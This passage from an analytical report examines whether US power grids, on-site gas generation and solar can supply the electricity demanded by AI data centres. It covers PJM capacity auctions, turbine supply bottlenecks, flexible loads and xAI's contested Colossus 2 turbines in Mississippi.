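| Solar with tracking panels | 10% | 7% | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Four-hour batteries | 59% | 57% | 42% | 23% | 19% |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% | 40% | 28% | 18% |
| Gas, combined cycle | 78% | 75% | 73% | 75% | 75% |
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Customers paid to cut their use | 91% | 90% | 84% | 76% | 75% |

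Solar rates so low because PJM expects most of its shortages in winter, often around dawn. Solar farms also produce at roughly the same hours, so a new one adds power on sunny afternoons, when existing farms already supply plenty.

Batteries lose value for a different reason, which is that they run out during long shortages. A 1 GW four-hour battery holds 4 GWh, so it can cover a 1 GW shortage for four hours but can supply only 0.5 GW throughout an eight-hour one. As companies install more of these batteries, they eliminate the short shortages and leave only the long ones. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026) describes a cold spell lasting several days, in which batteries run down on the first day and start the second empty because overnight demand is too high to recharge them.

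The ratings used to be far higher. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for 2023/2024 3IA, 2025/2026 BRA and 2026/2027 BRA* (2022) gave tracking solar 61% and four-hour batteries 94% for 2023/24. The ratings fell partly because PJM changed its method and now rates the next plant added instead of the average of those already there.

### Fifteen gigawatts for everyone

The United States adds barely 15 GW of accredited capacity a year after subtracting retirements, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who expect that to rise past 20 GW by the end of the decade. As a rough check, PJM's 2029/30 ratings count 20 GW of solar as 1.4 GW, 20 GW of four-hour batteries as 11.4 GW and 10 GW of gas as 7.5 GW. The total is about 20 GW before retirements, which is consistent with the 15 GW estimate. At the 2035/36 ratings, the same plants would count for less than 14 GW. Other regions use different ratings,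 and planners in some congested parts of Texas give additional solar no credit.

The 15 GW has to serve factories, homes and every other user as well as data centres. What matters for a new data centre is headroom:

headroom = accredited capacity − peak demand − required reserves

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that the US grid's headroom was close to zero and would turn negative by 2027. Negative headroom means that reserves are smaller than grid operators want, but it doesn't mean that there will be blackouts.

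The number of data centres that fit into 15 GW depends on how much power they actually draw. If they use about half of their grid connection on average, as Smith and colleagues assume, the 21 GW expected in 2026 might add only 10 or 11 GW to demand, and somewhat more on hot days. The grid could nearly keep up with that if other users needed little, but not with the 84 GW forecast for 2030, because even half of that is twice the accredited capacity added.

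S&P Global (2025) forecasts lower demand, counting only power from utilities. It expects American data centres to need 61.8 GW in 2025 and 134.4 GW in 2030, including crypto mining but excluding some company-owned sites. That growth averages 14.5 GW a year, almost exactly what Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the grid adds each year for all customers.

SemiAnalysis's model is private, and not everyone sees generation as the main problem. TrendForce (2026) wrote in June that most American power markets had enough generation for the data centre projects already approved. But companies want to build many more projects than have been approved.

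### PJM's missing gigawatts

PJM publishes the figures needed to calculate its headroom. It holds auctions in which power plants sell a promise to be available in a future year. The auction for the year starting in June 2027 was the first in which the whole region fell short of its reserve target, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). The peak demand figure in the table comes from PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026).

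| Step | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Forecast peak demand | 164,579 |
| With a 20% reserve, as nameplate capacity | 197,495 |
| The same requirement as accredited capacity, at an average rating of 77% | 152,400 |
| Bought in the auction | 134,478 |
| Provided by utilities that buy their own supply | 11,299 |
| Customers who cut their use when prices rise | 106 |
| Shortfall | 6,517 |

The accredited requirement is smaller than peak demand because plants are rated for the worst hours of the year, which are mostly in winter. On a summer afternoon, most plants can produce far more than their rating.

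The capacity bought in the auction gave a reserve of 14.4%, or 14.9% including the utilities that buy their own supply. The target was 20%, which PJM sets so that it should run short only once in ten years. PJM would have met the target if forecast peak demand had been about 7 GW lower.

The next auction, in July 2026, also fell short. PJM bought 138,318 MW for 2028/29, which was 6,831 MW too little, and the auction reserve was again 14.4%, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Accredited supply had grown by 3.7 GW, but new plants and upgrades provided only 525 MW of that. Most of the rest came from higher ratings for existing plants and from owners offering capacity they had previously held back. PJM (2026) said the shortfall meant smaller reserves and more risk, but not necessarily a failure to meet demand.

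The shortfall may also be smaller than it looks. PJM planned a special purchase of about 6,800 MW to fill it. By November, after utilities had cut their forecasts for large new loads, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 MW, about nine-tenths less (Howland, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026).

Critics had expected something like this. *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argued that some of the demand in PJM's forecasts defied logic. Developers often request power for the same project from several utilities, and in 2025 PJM began requiring some commitment from large customers before counting them in its short-term forecast. But the forecasts could rise again, and a reserve of 14.7% is still below the target.

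### Servers shipped and power delivered

TrendForce compares the power data centres would need to run the servers shipped with the power grids can deliver to them. The two begin to diverge in 2026, and the gap widens by 2028, according to its *AI Server Boom Outpaces U.S. Grid Buildout* (2026). TrendForce estimates that the world's data centres would need 490.7 GW in 2030 and that grids could deliver 222.6 GW after meeting all other demand, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce估資料中心用電需求年增31% 電網供應缺口自2028年擴大*. That leaves a gap of 268 GW, more than 170 GW of it in the United States.

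*AI伺服器吃電加速* (聯合新聞網) reports that TrendForce puts demand at 122.9 GW in 2025, 161 GW in 2026 and 211.1 GW in 2027. In this forecast, demand grows by 38 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and an average of 93 GW a year after that. AI servers account for nearly a quarter of the 2025 total and a third of the 2026 total, so they add about 23 GW in 2026, or a little over 30 GW with cooling and losses. The larger figure is within the range of 25 to 40 GW estimated from chip counts for AI chips sold that year.

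TrendForce says the real shortage will be smaller than this gap, which leaves out the power that data centres generate for themselves, so the gap is not a forecast of idle chips. TrendForce also expects almost all American projects with a scheduled grid connection to get power on time until 2028, partly because companies are putting servers into existing buildings. From 2028, it expects late grid connections to become the main cause of the gap.

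Most of the gap comes from TrendForce's high demand forecast. The next table compares its estimate of deliverable power with two lower forecasts. Gartner (2026) expects data centres to need 290 GW in 2030, and the IEA expects them to have about 240 GW of capacity. The three organisations may not be measuring exactly the same thing.

| Forecast | Demand in 2030 | Gap if grids can deliver 222.6 GW |
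|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | 490.7 GW | 268 GW |
| Gartner | 290 GW | 67 GW |
| IEA | 240 GW | 17 GW |

The IEA's figure already allows for shortages, so it is closer to a forecast of what companies will manage to build than of what they want to build.

### Why new supply arrives late

Before a power plant or a large data centre connects, engineers study how it will affect nearby lines and which ones need upgrades. In PJM these studies used to take many years. A plant scheduled to open by June 2027 had probably applied between 2015 and 2021, before the AI boom. PJM now studies projects in groups and expects the studies to take one to two years.

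By February 2026, PJM had finished studying projects totalling about 57 GW and had offered or signed connection agreements with them. Many will never open. Since 2020, developers have cancelled about 24 GW of projects that already had signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas plants. PJM concludes that the bottleneck has moved from its own studies to permits and equipment. It has an interest in saying so, because critics blame its studies for the shortage. Slow studies may also have led to some of the cancellations, if costs rose while developers waited years for an agreement. Still, faster studies alone would not have been enough to get the 57 GW built.

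Permitting caused 29% of the changes to construction schedules that PJM recorded from 2023 to 2025. Local opposition is a common cause of permitting problems. Columbia University's Sabin Center found that developers cancel at least 30% of large wind and solar projects while trying to get a site approved.

Waiting for equipment is the other big delay. Every power plant needs a transformer to raise its output to the voltage of the transmission lines. In PJM's region, the wait for these transformers and for gas turbines has grown from about 18 months to between three and four years. Building a typical gas plant now takes 44 months, up from 24, while a gigawatt of data centres can be built in 12 to 18 months.

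Data centres also wait for transformers and high-voltage breakers, the switches that cut off a faulty line. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a developer 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because this equipment isn't available. The developer may have put down a large deposit, while the utility often pays no penalty for being late.

PJM also has less old capacity to draw on, because its power companies closed about 54 GW of plants between 2011 and 2023. The closures removed the surplus just before data centres needed it, though they seemed reasonable at the time because new gas plants were replacing coal and demand was flat.

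### Homes, factories and cars

Data centres account for almost all the forecast growth in peak demand in PJM's region. In 2025, PJM forecast that peak demand would rise by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for roughly 30 GW of that (Power Magazine, 2026). PJM lowered its forecast slightly in January 2026, but in its report on the shortfall it still named data centres as the main cause.

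Data centres are also harder to supply than electric cars. PJM says that more than 90% of data centre load is continuous, while most electric cars can charge overnight. The grid therefore has to supply data centres at every hour, including winter dawns.

Data centres are still a small part of US electricity demand, and used about 5% of the grid's capacity in 2025. The "10x" in TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* is a ratio of growth rates. The insurance broker Howden found that data centre demand had grown by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. At 19% growth, data centres at first need roughly another 1% of the grid's capacity each year, which is half of what the grid adds. After about four years at the same rates, they would need nearly all of the capacity added each year.

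### Who pays for the shortage

PJM's capacity prices rose more than elevenfold in five auctions. PJM pays each supplier a daily price per megawatt, and the power companies that serve homes and businesses cover the cost.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
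| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in costs from the last four capacity auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). For the July 2026 auction, it attributes $6.3 billion, or 38%, to them. Phillips (2026), in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, urges caution about the July estimate because it was preliminary and the head of the monitoring firm has argued for a separate auction for data centres. The auction totals also overstate what customers pay, since some power companies own plants or have fixed their prices in advance.

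The last three prices were at or near a legal cap. The July auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap, according to PJM's simulation. PJM warns that a low cap discourages investment. But in the short run, PJM could not have bought much more at a higher price, because suppliers offered only about 1.3 GW that it did not buy, less than a fifth of the shortfall.

The effect on household bills varies a lot. In June 2025, New Jersey's utility board named capacity prices as the main cause of increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026). Maryland's consumer advocate expected customers of one utility, Pepco, to pay $2.50 a month more in 2026/27 and customers of another, BGE, to pay $3.36 less after credits.

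Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that, across the many grids it studies, the IEA has found no clear relationship yet between data centre growth and electricity prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, a new data centre that pays its share helps to cover fixed costs, and other customers' bills can fall. But PJM has run out of spare capacity, so each new load there raises the price for everyone.

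There is now a dispute over who should pay for PJM's special purchase. Under the plan, PJM would offer new suppliers contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. Buying all 6,831 MW at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year, before subtracting what the plants earn in normal auctions, while buying 630 MW would cost about $130 million a year. The new supply has to be running by 2032/33, four years after the shortage it is meant to fix.

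The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM, accepted most of the plan on 29 September 2026 but suspended it for five months (National Law Review, *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*, 2026). FERC was concerned that PJM's method for dividing the cost might miss large loads already included in its basic forecast, leaving other customers to pay for them. The Department of Energy similarly said that large loads, not households, should pay for the supply they need (Howland, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*, 2026).

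In October, PJM proposed to divide the cost between areas based on how much their large loads grow between summer 2026 and 2028/29. It hopes to open bidding on 1 March 2027, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). This split would protect areas with few data centres. Households could still pay towards their area's share, because PJM can't bill individual data centres. State regulators would have to do that, according to a statement published by the American Public Power Association.

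### Loads that can pause

All these shortages occur in a small number of hours. A grid needs enough plants to meet peak demand, so many of them stand idle for most of the year. A data centre that could cut its power use when supply is short could use those plants the rest of the time, without waiting for new ones.

Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much load could connect this way in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regional power systems, which serve about 95% of American peak demand. They added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of it would have to pause to keep total demand below the region's highest summer or winter peak. They raised it until the pauses reached a set share of the electricity the new load would otherwise use in a year.

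| Share of electricity given up | New load that could connect | Hours a year with some reduction | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

At a curtailment rate of 0.25%, the country could connect new load equal to five times the accredited capacity it adds in a year. The data centres would rarely have to shut down completely. In almost nine-tenths of the hours when they had to cut their use, they could keep at least half of their load running.

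Giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity is equivalent to losing 22 hours at full power. For each gigawatt, that lost time would cost about $25–33 million at Patel's rental prices, while connecting a month earlier is worth around $1 billion. Some owners already accept more downtime. Meta aims to run many of its own AI data centres 99% of the time, which allows 88 hours a year without power, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

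The 76 GW is how much new load past peaks would allow, and several things would reduce it. Norris and colleagues left out limits on transmission lines and on how quickly power plants can start up. They also assumed that a grid able to meet its highest peak in a season can supply the same amount at any other time that season. But in October 2026, unusually warm weather arrived while many of PJM's plants were closed for maintenance. PJM issued an alert, and the federal government authorised it to use customers' backup generators as a last resort, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*.

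Long shortages are harder for flexible data centres to handle. The average pause in the Duke estimate lasts about two hours, but PJM increasingly worries about cold spells that last for days. Its rating for customers who agree to cut their use falls from 91% to 76% by 2035/36. PJM also can't yet meet its forecast peak while keeping its full reserve, so flexible data centres would avoid worsening the shortfall but wouldn't close it.

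Trials of temporarily cutting data centres' power use have been promising but small. In Phoenix in 2025, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 GPUs in an Oracle data centre by 25% for three hours while keeping the important jobs running. Those GPUs draw well under a megawatt. Later that year, Google agreed with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its AI work when their grids are short of power.

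Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could make room for tens of gigawatts of new load, but they doubt that this will happen soon because of contracts and regulations. PJM's experience so far supports them. In August 2026, PJM proposed to let large loads connect without new supply of their own if they agreed to cut back before an emergency. FERC rejected the proposal on 9 October, saying that it intruded on the states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large loads. FERC did approve a register of customers that need 50 MW or more, which should make it harder to count the same project twice.

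PJM tried again on 16 November, asking FERC to approve new kinds of grid service, including one that doesn't guarantee power at all times, and a 12-month process that would study new loads and new power plants together. The services could begin in March 2027, but PJM doesn't expect to accept the first applications for the faster study until late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The first results would therefore come in late 2028.

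Texas has moved faster. Since July 2026, its grid operator, ERCOT, has had rules that let a data centre connect at full size if it accepts temporary cuts when transmission lines are overloaded. A 150 MW site might have to drop to 100 MW then, until new lines let ERCOT lift the limit. Sites that build their own power plants can run more of their planned load early, but according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, ERCOT stresses that this doesn't speed up the grid connection.

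## Can data centres build their own power plants fast enough?

An AI company that can't get a grid connection in time can build its own power plant on site, behind the meter, usually one that burns natural gas. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that developers mostly want these plants running in 2027 or 2028, while utilities' dates for grid connections often slip towards 2030. Most developers see the plant as a temporary supply until the grid connection arrives. Others don't want a connection at all. Meta, for example, designed its Ohio campus to stay off PJM's grid permanently.

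### Four ways to turn gas into electricity

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins blades that drive a generator. The largest turbines produce hundreds of megawatts each. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust then boils water for a steam turbine, which gets more electricity from the same gas.

Aircraft-derived turbines are jet engines adapted to drive generators, and are much smaller than the turbines in large gas power plants. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the developer Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Texas to have 19 of them, each producing about 35 MW. Piston engines work like the engines in trucks and ships. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

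| Equipment | Typical efficiency | Wait for delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Large turbines in a combined-cycle plant | About 60% | Three to five years |
| Aircraft-derived turbines | About 40% | Months if rented or used, years if new |
| Piston engines | About 45% | Shorter than for large turbines |
| Fuel cells | 50–60% | Months |

The efficiencies are rounded engineering values, and the wait time given for fuel cells is from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt. Patel said in March 2026 that the alternatives could cost as much as $3,500.

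Combined-cycle plants are the cheapest and most efficient option, but in some regions they take four to six years from planning to operation. Large turbines are also poorly suited to powering a single site. A 300 MW data centre that runs on one 300 MW turbine needs a second one as backup during repairs, which doubles the cost. If it runs on ten 30 MW engines instead, one or two spares are enough.

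### The queue for large turbines

GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan dominate the market for large gas turbines. World demand averaged 30 GW a year in the decade before the pandemic and has now passed 100 GW a year, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Manufacturers booked US orders for 51 GW of heavy-duty turbines in 2025, compared with an average of less than 10 GW a year over the past 20 years, according to S&P Global.

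The order figures in the next table come from ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, Penrod's *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (2026) and Banker.bg's *Siemens Energy отчита 30% ръст на поръчките на газови турбини* (2026). GE Vernova's total includes reserved production slots as well as firm orders.

| Maker | Orders | Plan for production |
|---|---|---|
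| GE Vernova | At least 130 GW by the end of 2026 | 30 GW a year by 2030 |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW of large turbines in August 2026 | Twice the fiscal 2024 level by fiscal 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 12 GW of firm orders and 12 GW of new reservations in the last quarter of 2025 | Further expansion |

In December, GE Vernova said it expected to have at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. At 30 GW a year, that is five years of work, so the company would be sold out through 2032. New contracts cost 10–20% more than contracts for comparable equipment did at the end of 2025.

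Turbine makers are expanding, but more slowly than orders have grown. Mitsubishi is spending $490 million to expand its factory in Savannah, Georgia (Pattanaik, 2026, *Mitsubishi Power reveals $490m expansion of Savannah facility*). The research firm BloombergNEF expects global capacity to make heavy-duty turbines to grow by 59% by 2030, and capacity to make aircraft-derived turbines by 39%. It also expects heavy-duty machines to make up 72% of the total by then. Together, these figures imply that total manufacturing capacity will grow by roughly half.

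Data centres compete with utilities for turbines. About a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 buyers are data centre operators. At Mitsubishi, utilities and independent power producers placed 94% of new turbine orders in 2024 and 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*), but some of them are buying turbines to supply data centres.

A single AI project can take a large part of the supply. GE Vernova has a contract with SoftBank for almost 8 GW at one site in Ohio, more than a quarter of the annual output it hopes to reach by 2030. SoftBank has paid more than half the contract's value, but large shipments won't come until 2028 and 2029.

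The order books may overstate how many turbines customers will use. Patel says that people who foresaw the shortage bought production slots between 2023 and 2025 and now resell them at a markup. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a surge in turbines offered for resale, and SemiAnalysis has warned that orders may be at a temporary peak. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, expects the backlog to keep growing past 2027. His company sells turbines, so he has an interest in predicting strong demand, but large advance payments like SoftBank's are some evidence that those buyers are serious.

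### Blades and vanes

Musk said on Cheeky Pint that turbines were sold out through 2030 because of two parts, the rotating blades and the fixed vanes that direct gas onto them. He said a buyer could get everything else 12 to 18 months sooner, but only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes, and all had huge backlogs.

Turbine blades and vanes have to survive temperatures of 1,650 to 1,980°C, according to Mint's *SpaceX to set up Turbine Blade Foundry in Texas*. That is above the melting point of the nickel alloys used, so the hottest parts have narrow channels inside for cooling air. To make one of these parts, a foundry forms wax around a ceramic core, covers the wax with a ceramic shell, melts the wax out and pours in metal. Removing the core leaves the channels. A batch often takes 60 to 90 weeks from start to finish, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX starts in-house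 turbine blade manufacturing to boost gas-powered generator output*.

New competitors find the process hard to copy because it destroys the wax and the core, so they can learn little about it from a finished blade. More than half the blades from a new production line may be scrap for a long time, a SemiAnalysis analyst said in iDNES.cz's *Musk chce vstoupit do plynové energetiky. SpaceX má vyrábět díly pro turbíny*. The vacuum furnaces alone take more than two years to arrive.

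Other evidence mostly supports Musk, though he described the problem too narrowly. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Is Coming For A $10B Market, Says Jefferies* reports that the investment bank Jefferies names four established casting companies instead of three. Managers at Siemens Energy told Instrumental, a manufacturing software company, that the tightest bottleneck was large castings and forgings, which include rotors as well as blades. BloombergNEF also places the bottleneck before final assembly.

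Casting output is growing too. Howmet Aerospace (2026), one of the four companies, reported that its revenue from gas turbine parts rose by 45% in a year. Part of that came from a larger market share, and some may have come from higher prices, so total casting output probably grew by less.

SpaceX is building a foundry for turbine parts in Bastrop, Texas. Musk says the foundry could bring new turbines into use up to 18 months earlier. SpaceX already makes rocket engine parts from similar alloys, and it can tolerate more scrap than a company that has to sell its blades at a profit. But Jefferies thinks SpaceX's turbine parts could take four years, until 2030.

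### Sixteen makers instead of three

When his interviewer brought up Musk's point about blades, Patel replied, "There are so many other ways to make energy. Just be inefficient." His firm was tracking more than 16 makers of gas-fired generating equipment, with data centre orders totalling hundreds of gigawatts. The cloud company Nebius, for example, is powering a Microsoft data centre in New Jersey with ship engines. Patel expects piston engines, aircraft-derived turbines, fuel cells and other options to supply tens of gigawatts each by the end of the decade.

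Some of these machines depend on the same foundries as the large turbines. Aircraft-derived turbines need cast blades, and BloombergNEF says their makers compete for parts with the aerospace, oil and gas, and defence industries. The chairman of Japan's Kawasaki Heavy Industries told Nikkei Asia that the company has a backlog of about five years for its small and medium turbines, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Piston engines and fuel cells have no such blades in their main power-producing parts, so Patel's answer is more convincing for them than for turbines.

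SemiAnalysis has become more confident about on-site power. In March, Patel expected it to supply about half of new data centre capacity by the end of the decade. By June, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected it to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. They also expected data centres to be buying more than 50 GW of equipment a year by 2029.

The June forecast is consistent with SemiAnalysis's forecast for data centres. If annual additions grow at a constant percentage rate from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, they reach about 59 GW in 2029. With spares equal to 25% of the load, 50 GW of generators can support 40 GW, or about two-thirds of the data centres added that year.

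Finding enough generators looks harder. Patel's interviewer cited an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate that the three big turbine makers could produce 60 GW a year. If half went to the United States, in line with its share of 2025 orders, and a fifth of that half went straight to data centres, data centres would get only 6 GW a year. The fifth is a guess based on GE Vernova's count of buyers, and large orders like SoftBank's could raise it. But more than 40 GW a year would still have to come from smaller makers, or from turbines that utilities wanted.

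Smaller makers can expand. Patel says fuel cell makers recover the cost of new production lines quickly, and car engine factories have spare capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that getting around the limits at GE Vernova and Siemens Energy "proved far easier than many had feared". Orders for hundreds of gigawatts are good evidence of demand, but they don't show that the makers can deliver 50 GW in one year.

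### Why expensive power is worth buying

AI companies can pay far more for electricity than most other customers because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. Patel gives the example of an H100, which costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, including the chip, the building and the power. Doubling the price of power raises that to about $1.50, so power makes up about 10 cents, or 7%, of the original cost.

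That fits the H100's power draw. With its share of the server, cooling and everything else, each chip needs up to 1.78 kW:

$0.10 ÷ 1.78 kWh = 5.6 cents per kWh

This is a plausible price for a large American customer. Some AI laboratories have agreed to pay $2.40 an hour for H100s, which is a dollar more than the owner's cost. At that rate, electricity could become 11 times as expensive before the owner lost money.

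The same holds for the cost of the power plant. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of IT power might need 1.5 GW of power plant capacity. Paying $3,500 per kilowatt instead of $1,500 would then add $3 billion, or about three months of rent at $10–13 billion a year. If the more expensive plant starts running more than a few months before the cheaper one, it is probably worth the extra money, even without counting the computing's value to the company's products.

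Musk's interviewers on Cheeky Pint put energy at 10–15% of a data centre's total cost, higher than Patel's 7%. At that share, doubling the price of energy would add 10–15% to the cost of computing, which most buyers could still afford while chips are scarce.

The number of generators buyers can get depends on factory capacity as well as on what they can afford. When factories are full, a higher bid only takes a turbine from another customer, possibly a utility that needed it to supply homes and other businesses. Higher prices increase production only after manufacturers have expanded.

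The advantage also lasts only while grid connections are slow. Eisaku Ito, Mitsubishi's chief executive, expects data centres to return to utilities because of the cost of off-grid power, according to Penrod. His company sells mostly to utilities, so he has an interest in that outcome. But the many developers who treat on-site power as a temporary measure seem to expect the same.

### Spares, gas and workers

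A grid stays reliable by sharing spare capacity among thousands of power plants, but an off-grid data centre has to buy its own. Musk allowed 20–25% extra capacity to cover generators out of service. Backup diesel generators for the whole site would add about $1 billion per gigawatt. Some operators now accept more downtime instead. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that on-site power would be unaffordable if AI companies still insisted on the 99.99% or 99.999% availability that was once standard.

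The site also needs a gas pipeline with spare capacity. At 40% efficiency, a plant producing 1 GW burns about 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, so 40 GW of new on-site load running at full power would need about 8 billion. American production is a little over 100 billion cubic feet a day, so each year that added 40 GW would take roughly another 7–8% of it. An engine's price and delivery time don't include the wells and pipelines needed to supply that gas. The price also leaves out the climate damage from burning it, and generating 1 GW this way all year emits about 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

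Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint". At the peak, about 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW data centre in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 21 GW at once would take almost 90,000 people, and 84 GW about 350,000. Only some of them would be electricians, and the United States has around 800,000 electricians, but most already have other jobs. Patel expects electricians' wages to double or triple again.

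He also expects companies to need fewer workers per gigawatt. Factories in Asia could assemble blocks of about 2 MW with the electrical equipment already connected, or entire rows of servers with cooling and networking. Workers on site would then have far fewer cables and pipes to connect.

### Colossus 2

Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has built on-site power faster than almost anyone else. Its Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, but the power plant is a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi. Musk said on Cheeky Pint that xAI moved the plant across the state border after permit problems in Tennessee. Starting in June 2024, xAI had run up to 35 turbines without a permit at its first Memphis data centre. Fifteen received permits in July 2025, according to Clubic's *Le data center xAI d’Elon Musk fonctionnerait avec près de 50 turbines*.

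Mississippi regulators treated xAI's turbines as mobile because they stood on trailers, which let the company run them for a year without an air permit. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026, arguing that the turbines were an ordinary power plant.

| Date | Turbines and permits at Southaven |
|---|---|
| August–December 2025 | xAI installs turbines on trailers |
| March 2026 | Mississippi grants a permit for 41 permanent turbines |
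| April 2026 | At least 27 turbines on site, with a capacity of at least 495 MW; the NAACP sues |
| May 2026 | 46 turbines on site |
| July 2026 | 59 turbines on site |
| August 2026 | xAI promises to replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant |
| 30 October 2026 | A federal judge rules that the turbines are not mobile and lets the case continue |

The April count and capacity come from the NAACP's complaint, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The July count and the August promise come from Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

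According to the dates in the complaint, xAI installed the first turbines in less than 20 weeks. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say a new gas plant for the grid takes at least four years to develop. But the turbines at Southaven cover only part of what the site needs. If all 59 turbines match the average size of the first 27, they would provide about 1.1 GW. Musk's rule is that a gigawatt of generating capacity powers 330,000 GB300s, so the turbines would power about 360,000 of the 860,000 planned for the Colossus buildings. The other 500,000 would need another 1.5 GW from the grid or new plants.

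The NAACP's lawyers estimate that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute to ozone pollution. Memphis airport emitted 1,077 tons in the latest federal inventory, according to Clubic. The American Lung Association already gives DeSoto County, where the plant stands, a failing grade for ozone, and some families live about a kilometre from the turbines.

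The NAACP and other groups have asked Mississippi to withdraw its permit for the 41 permanent turbines. They argue that the state used inaccurate pollution estimates, didn't require the cleanest available turbines and hurried the process under pressure from xAI, according to the Greek news site Insider.gr. Permits of this kind usually follow years of consultation.

The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case, arguing that Colossus 2 supports national security, but the court refused. It hasn't yet decided whether to order an immediate halt to the turbines. The permitted replacement plant won't be ready until at least August 2027, so without such an order xAI could run unpermitted turbines for two years or more.

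If the ruling on mobile turbines stands, other developers in Mississippi will have to allow time for permits, and the 20-week installation will be a poor guide to how quickly they can build. Many developers are going to Texas instead, where permits for on-site gas are easier to get. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report plans there for behind-the-meter sites of more than 5 GW each, though they think only a few of the announced campuses that size are real.

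## Can solar power keep up with chip shipments?

A solar farm has no turbine blades, gas pipeline or exhaust, so it avoids many of the problems that delay gas plants. But panels produce nothing at night and little under thick cloud, while a data centre needs power all the time.

At a capacity factor of 25%, typical of a sunny part of the United States, a steady load of 1 GW needs about 4 GW of panels. Suppose companies add 20 GW of IT power in a year. With cooling and losses they need about 26 GW at the site, which is near the low end of the estimates for all the AI chips shipped in 2026:

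26 GW ÷ 0.25 = 104 GW of panels

At a 25% capacity factor, a solar panel produces as much electricity in a day as it would in six hours at full power. If all of that output came in six hours, batteries would have to cover the other 18, and a 26 GW load would need 468 GWh of storage. Panels produce some power for ten hours or more, so the batteries can be smaller. A West Texas design in S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) has enough storage for 14.4 hours, or about 374 GWh for 26 GW.

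These figures assume that every chip runs at full power day and night, which overstates how much solar capacity is needed. Battery losses and long cloudy spells increase the amount needed.

### Panels and batteries

The table compares 104 GW with the solar panels that factories can make and with those that people install. The world total comes from the trade association SolarPower Europe, and the American figure is the forecast by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues for solar farms on the grid.

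| | Panels per year | 104 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| China's factory capacity | About 1,500 GW | 7% |
| Installed worldwide, 2024 | About 600 GW | 17% |
| Installed in China, 2025 | 315 GW | 33% |
| Expected in the United States | More than 20 GW | Up to 520% |

China's factories alone could therefore easily supply the panels. The United States would have to install about five times as many panels as it does now and use them all for data centres.

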